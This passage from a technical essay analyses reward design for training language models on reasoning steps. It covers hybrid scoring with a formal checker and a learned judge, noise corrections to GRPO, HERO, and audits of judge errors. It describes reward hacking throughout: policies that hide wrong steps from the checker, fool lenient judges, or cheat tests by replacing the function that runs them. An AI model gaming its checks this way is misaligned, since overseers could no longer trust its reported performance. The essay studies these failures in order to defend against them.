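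El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimated the error rates of real reward models and then applied the same formula to them. To estimate the rates, they set aside a fifth of a school mathematics dataset, changed numbers in half of the correct answers, and counted the reward model's mistakes. One model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Using the correction in a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model.

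These gains are weak evidence about routing. When every answer goes through the same verifier, subtracting the group mean removes the constant part of the correction. The rest multiplies every advantage by the same number, which is 1/0.588 = 1.7 for AceMath. The correction therefore strengthened the reward relative to the penalty on drift but didn't change how the answers ranked. It would change the ranking in a hybrid score, because it applies only to the judge's verdicts.

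Ordinary GRPO also removes the multiplier, as El Mansouri and colleagues prove, which makes that correction ineffective. Yet their run with it differs from the uncorrected run by 3.7 points with one reward model and 0.8 with the other. If the code matches the description, both differences are due to chance, and the larger one exceeds the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points that they report for their full correction in ordinary GRPO.

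In a group that mixes both routes, dividing by the standard deviation distorts the rewards instead of cancelling them. For example, suppose eight chains contain the same correct step, four worded as equations and four as prose. If every verdict is a pass, the equations earn 1 and the prose earns 0.867, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. Averaged over all combinations of verdicts, the four prose chains have a combined advantage of about −1.0 when the step is correct and −0.4 when it is wrong, compared with +1.7 for a wrong step under the original rewards. Rewards that are neutral before normalization therefore favour the checker afterwards. A designer might welcome that, but it would also discourage good prose. Both research teams avoid dividing by the standard deviation of the uncorrected verdicts. Cai and colleagues use a fixed or slowly changing scale. El Mansouri and colleagues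 either skip the division or use an estimate of what the standard deviation would be if the verifier made no errors.

### When the judge gets easier to fool

Neutral payments depend on the judge's error rates, and training can change those. If the judge comes to pass 70% of wrong steps, a wrong step earns

0.70 × 0.867 − 0.30 × 0.467 = 0.467

Solving the equations again for the new rate gives 0.96 for a pass and −2.24 for a fail. Until the designer switches to these values, the policy gains almost half a point by hiding a wrong step from the checker.

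Judges' errors do shift in this direction. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks policies trained on medical questions, where a weak judge checked whole responses against a list of criteria. Of the criteria that the judge newly credited, about 39% were credited wrongly early in training, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, add that a strong judge showed no such trend. They also describe a judge without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. This comparison involved no training, so a judge may become less reliable simply because the policy improves. Catching only 17% of wrong answers means falsely accepting 83%, and at that rate a wrong step would earn 0.64 under the payments set for a rate of 35%.

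Even outdated payments do some good. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealized form of GRPO with a single verifier. They prove that accuracy improves when the verifier passes correct responses at a higher rate than wrong ones, stalls when the two rates are equal, and collapses when the order reverses. They found the same turning point when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the verdicts.

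Applied to steps, that result shows when mixing the checks would make training favour wrong steps. If correct steps go to the checker and wrong ones to the judge, the original payments favour wrong steps once the judge passes more than 80% of them. At 85%, the mixture favours wrong steps even though either check alone would favour correct ones. With the neutral payments, wrong steps gain no advantage until the judge passes 95% of them, the same rate at which it passes correct steps.

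Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested these corrections against errors that a policy can learn to trigger. In one study they cover, the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, and a related correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

### Why the payments depend on the aggregation rule

If a chain's score is the sum or average of its step scores, neutral steps add up to a neutral chain of a given length. Minimum scoring breaks this. Two correct steps earn 0.80² = 0.64 on average from the checker. From the judge, both pass 90.25% of the time and the chain scores 0.867. Otherwise it scores −0.467, so the average is

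0.9025 × 0.867 − 0.0975 × 0.467 = 0.737

The judge's route is ahead again by almost 0.10, although each step taken alone is neutral.

Multiplying the step scores keeps the averages equal if the verdicts are independent, but it also rewards paired failures. If the judge rejects two steps, their combined score is (−0.467)² = 0.218, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A policy could reliably get this score by writing two steps so bad that the judge is certain to reject them.

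### HERO keeps the judge within narrow bands

A designer can also limit how much the judge's score matters. In HERO, introduced by Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a rule-based program first compares each final answer with the key. A reward model then scores each full response, and HERO rescales those scores separately for the accepted and rejected answers in a group:

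rejected answers: −α + 2α × position

accepted answers: 1 − β + 2β × position

Position runs from 0 for the lowest reward-model score in that part of the group to 1 for the highest. With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected answer always scores below an accepted one, however high its reward-model score.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers the rules could check, and separately on 2,000 problems where the rules often failed. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and two without. GPT-4o graded the last two, so those figures depend on another learned judge.

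| Reward | Easy training problems, easy tests | Easy training problems, hard tests | Hard training problems, easy tests | Hard training problems, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Rules only | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO scored highest in every column, though its lead over the reward model alone was small after training on the hard problems. Adding the two scores with fixed weights did much worse. On one of the hard benchmarks, the weighted sums scored 60% to 61%, about the same as rules alone, while HERO scored 73%. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion brought no clear improvement.

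HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight (three times, according to the appendix) to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. As described, this weight multiplies every reward in a group equally, so dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. The researchers report gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points from the weighting, so their code may apply it at a different stage.

The same division by the standard deviation restores the reward model's influence when the rules reject every answer in a group. If one of eight rejected answers scores 0.05 and the others −0.05, its advantage is the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. On problems the policy can't solve, the reward model alone therefore determines what GRPO reinforces, and the policy could learn to output a lone "{" more often, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Rescaling by position adds to the reward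 model's influence because it stretches even a trivial difference in scores across the whole band.

HERO also gains most in those groups. When Tao and colleagues used the reward model only to rank rejected answers, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard ones. They found that ranking accepted answers mattered less. In a run that used only the reward model on hard problems, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to nearly zero by step 150, while the reward kept rising. Tao and colleagues report no such collapse with HERO, but acknowledge that a policy may still exploit the reward model's biases within a band.

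HERO's rules give a verdict on every answer, but a step that avoids the formal checker has no verdict. A designer could put such steps in the rejected band. A step could then gain at most 0.10 before normalization by evading the checker, but correct steps that Lean can't express would earn almost nothing. A separate band from 0.4 to 0.6 would give those steps more credit, but any wrong step that avoided the checker would also earn at least 0.4.

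A narrow band of judge scores cannot be neutral between the two routes. At the assumed rates, neutrality requires the judge's pass and fail scores to be 1.33 points apart, whereas HERO gets its protection by keeping them within 0.10 points of each other.

### Measuring the judge's errors during training

Setting rewards so that neither route earns more requires up-to-date error rates, and the judge's own verdicts can't provide them. Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record looks the same whether all the responses a verifier accepts are correct or some are wrong, so the error rates have to come from outside that record.

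One way to estimate b and d is to have the judge score every step that Lean has already settled, which takes one extra judge call per step. The share of proved steps that the judge passes estimates b. Estimating d requires steps that Lean has disproved, not just failed to prove, because many unproved steps are correct.

The steps Lean can settle differ from the ones that reach the judge. Suppose half of the wrong steps on the judge's route could be formalized with more effort, and the judge passes 20% of those but 50% of the rest. The judge's true pass rate for wrong steps is 35%, but a test limited to formalizable steps finds 20%. Payments based on that figure are 0.853 for a pass and −0.213 for a fail, so a wrong step that can't be formalized earns 0.32 on average. This rewards the policy for making more of its mistakes in steps the test can't cover.

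Another model can narrow this gap by taking a sample of the judge's steps, writing out the definite claim behind the prose in each, and sending it to Lean. For example, "Equal percentages balance out" becomes "for every price P, 1.2 × 0.8P = P", which Lean can disprove. But the model that rewrites a step may also correct its error, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Steps that no one can formalize still need an audit by an expert or a much stronger model. Auditors have to choose steps at random and include those the judge rejected for the estimate to be fair. Suppose 2,000 steps reach the judge, of which 1,400 are correct and 600 are wrong. At the assumed rates, it passes 1,540 and rejects 460. Auditing a tenth of each group would find about 21 wrong steps among 154 passes and 39 among 46 rejections, so d, the share of wrong steps that the judge passes, is about 21/60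 = 0.35. Auditing only the passes would show that about 14% of them are wrong, which isn't enough to calculate d.

With only 60 wrong steps in the sample, the estimate could easily be off by 0.12 in either direction, which shifts the pay for a wrong step by 0.16. The formula in El Mansouri and colleagues' paper gives an idea of how much precision costs. To be 95% sure of estimating the difference b − d to within a tenth of its value, a designer would need about 2,400 correct steps and as many wrong ones. (The formula is a conservative bound, so fewer might do.)

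Cai and colleagues tried a version of this for final answers during training. They had a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based program had rejected. They scaled up the number it accepted to estimate the program's false rejections, and averaged the estimate over recent updates. This method tracks only false rejections, so to detect a judge that is too lenient, the designer has to recheck what the judge accepts.

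Judges that the policy never trained against can provide a warning with less work than an audit. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, recommends having a panel of these judges check the accepted outputs and reporting the share they reject. If that share rises during training, the policy has probably learned to satisfy the judge it trained against. The survey also warns that a one-off correction stops working after more training, because the policy moves towards outputs that the verifier gets wrong. The panel can't replace an audit, because language models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

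### Making audits expensive for wrong steps

Audits can also enter the reward directly. Suppose a pass from the judge pays 1, a fail pays 0, and an audit examines a random 5% of all steps on the judge's route. A wrong step that an audit finds gets −F instead of its usual payment. Evasion stops paying when

0.95 × 0.35 − 0.05F ≤ 0

so F has to be at least 6.65. If the judge comes to pass 70% of wrong steps, the minimum doubles to 13.3.

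Auditing only the steps that the judge passes removes this dependence on d. A wrong step that passes then has a 95% chance of keeping its point and a 5% chance of losing F, so F has to be at least 0.95/0.05 = 19. To make correct steps neutral as well, the designer can award 0.842 points for a pass, which lowers the minimum penalty to 16. The designer doesn't need to estimate how often the judge passes wrong steps, so the penalty remains large enough even if the policy learns to fool the judge.

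This approach depends on accurate audits. If the auditor treated a missing Lean proof as a sign of error, it would mark a fifth of correct steps as wrong, and each correct step on the judge's route would lose about 0.16 on average. The penalty should apply only when a disproof or a careful reading shows that the step is wrong.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO limits the effect of a large penalty on a single response because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, the penalized response's advantage can't fall below about −2.5. As the penalty grows, the advantage of every other response, including wrong ones that the audit missed, approaches +0.35. A penalty of 19 therefore does little more than a penalty of 5, and the expected-value calculation above no longer holds.

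Their own method uses a small penalty and chooses carefully where to audit. A pass normally gets a reward of 1 and a fail gets 0, but a response that passes by cheating gets −1. When every pass in a group is a cheat, this reverses the sign of every advantage, so GRPO discourages the cheats as strongly as it would have reinforced them. Giving the cheats 0 would make all the rewards in the group equal, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

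The audits start with the groups that have the fewest passes, because a cheating response gets the largest advantage when few others pass. In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.75 for a response that passes alone, compared with 0.56 for each response when 12 pass. Groups with few passes tend to come from hard problems, where HERO also relies most on its reward model.

Li and colleagues tested this on whole programs. They began with a 4-billion-parameter model that cheated in about 24% of its attempts at programming problems, for example by replacing the function that ran the tests. They then audited a third of the passing programs, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes, which brought cheating close to zero within about ten updates in all three runs. With the same penalty and audit rate, the cheating rate late in training was 36% to 52% when they chose groups at random and 46%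 to 56% when they chose individual programs at random.

In a second task, a number puzzle, random audits with scaled-up penalties did suppress cheating, but the policies ended up 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate than with the targeted method. Auditing every pass gave about the same accuracy as the targeted method, which needed 28% as many audits.

Nobody appears to have tried this on the steps of a hybrid score. A designer could start by auditing groups in which only one or two chains score well, and do so because of the judge's ratings. Because these audits would concentrate on hard problems, they would give a biased estimate of the judge's error rates. The designer would still need to audit a small random sample as well.

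### Treating a missing check as a bad sign

Even without an audit, the absence of a formal check can be informative. Economists have studied a similar question in markets where a seller can prove a product's quality but may stay silent. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller can't hide poor quality for long by staying silent if everyone knows that proof is available and free.

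Suppose three sellers have goods worth 10, 6 and 2. If none of them offers proof, buyers pay the average, 6. The first seller gains by proving that his goods are worth 10. The average of the remaining two falls to 4, so the second seller also offers proof. Only the worst seller stays silent, and buyers correctly take silence as a sign of poor quality.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this process can stop early. Some sellers may have no evidence to offer, and buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who are hiding something. Bad sellers can then stay silent and pass as uninformed.

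Steps that can't be formalized provide the same shelter in a hybrid score. Suppose 30% of steps can't be formalized, 20% of all steps are wrong, and errors are equally common in both kinds. If the policy words every wrong formalizable step so that it avoids the checker, the steps without a formal check are

- the 30% that can't be formalized, of which a fifth are wrong (6% of all steps)
- the wrong formalizable steps (0.70 × 0.20 = 14% of all steps)

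With evasion, unformalized steps make up 44% of all steps, and 20/44 of them, or about 45%, are wrong, compared with 20% without evasion. Evasion also raises the share of wrong steps among the unformalized steps that the judge passes from 8% to 23%, so the judge's approval is weaker evidence that a step is correct.

This inferred probability should not be used directly as the reward. If every unformalized step earned 0.55, its chance of being correct, a model would still gain 0.55 for a wrong step by keeping it away from the checker. *LogicTrack* gives unformalized steps zero, which removes the gain but treats every honest explanation like a hidden error.

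The inference is more useful when the designer applies it to each kind of step separately. If only 2% of algebra steps truly resist formalization, an algebra step without a formal check is wrong about 93% of the time under the same assumptions. The designer could give those steps no reward, or send them to a stronger translator, with little harm to honest reasoning. A choice of strategy rarely has a formal version, so a missing check is almost no evidence that the choice is wrong. Better translators strengthen the inference because they leave fewer honest steps without a formal check.

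These percentages assume that the policy can tell which steps are wrong and avoids formal checks only on those. It may not be able to tell. If it learns to write more loosely everywhere, correct and wrong steps lose their formal checks at the same rate, and the share of wrong steps among the unchecked ones stays at 20%. A random audit can distinguish the two cases, and the designer would need its result before penalizing vague wording.
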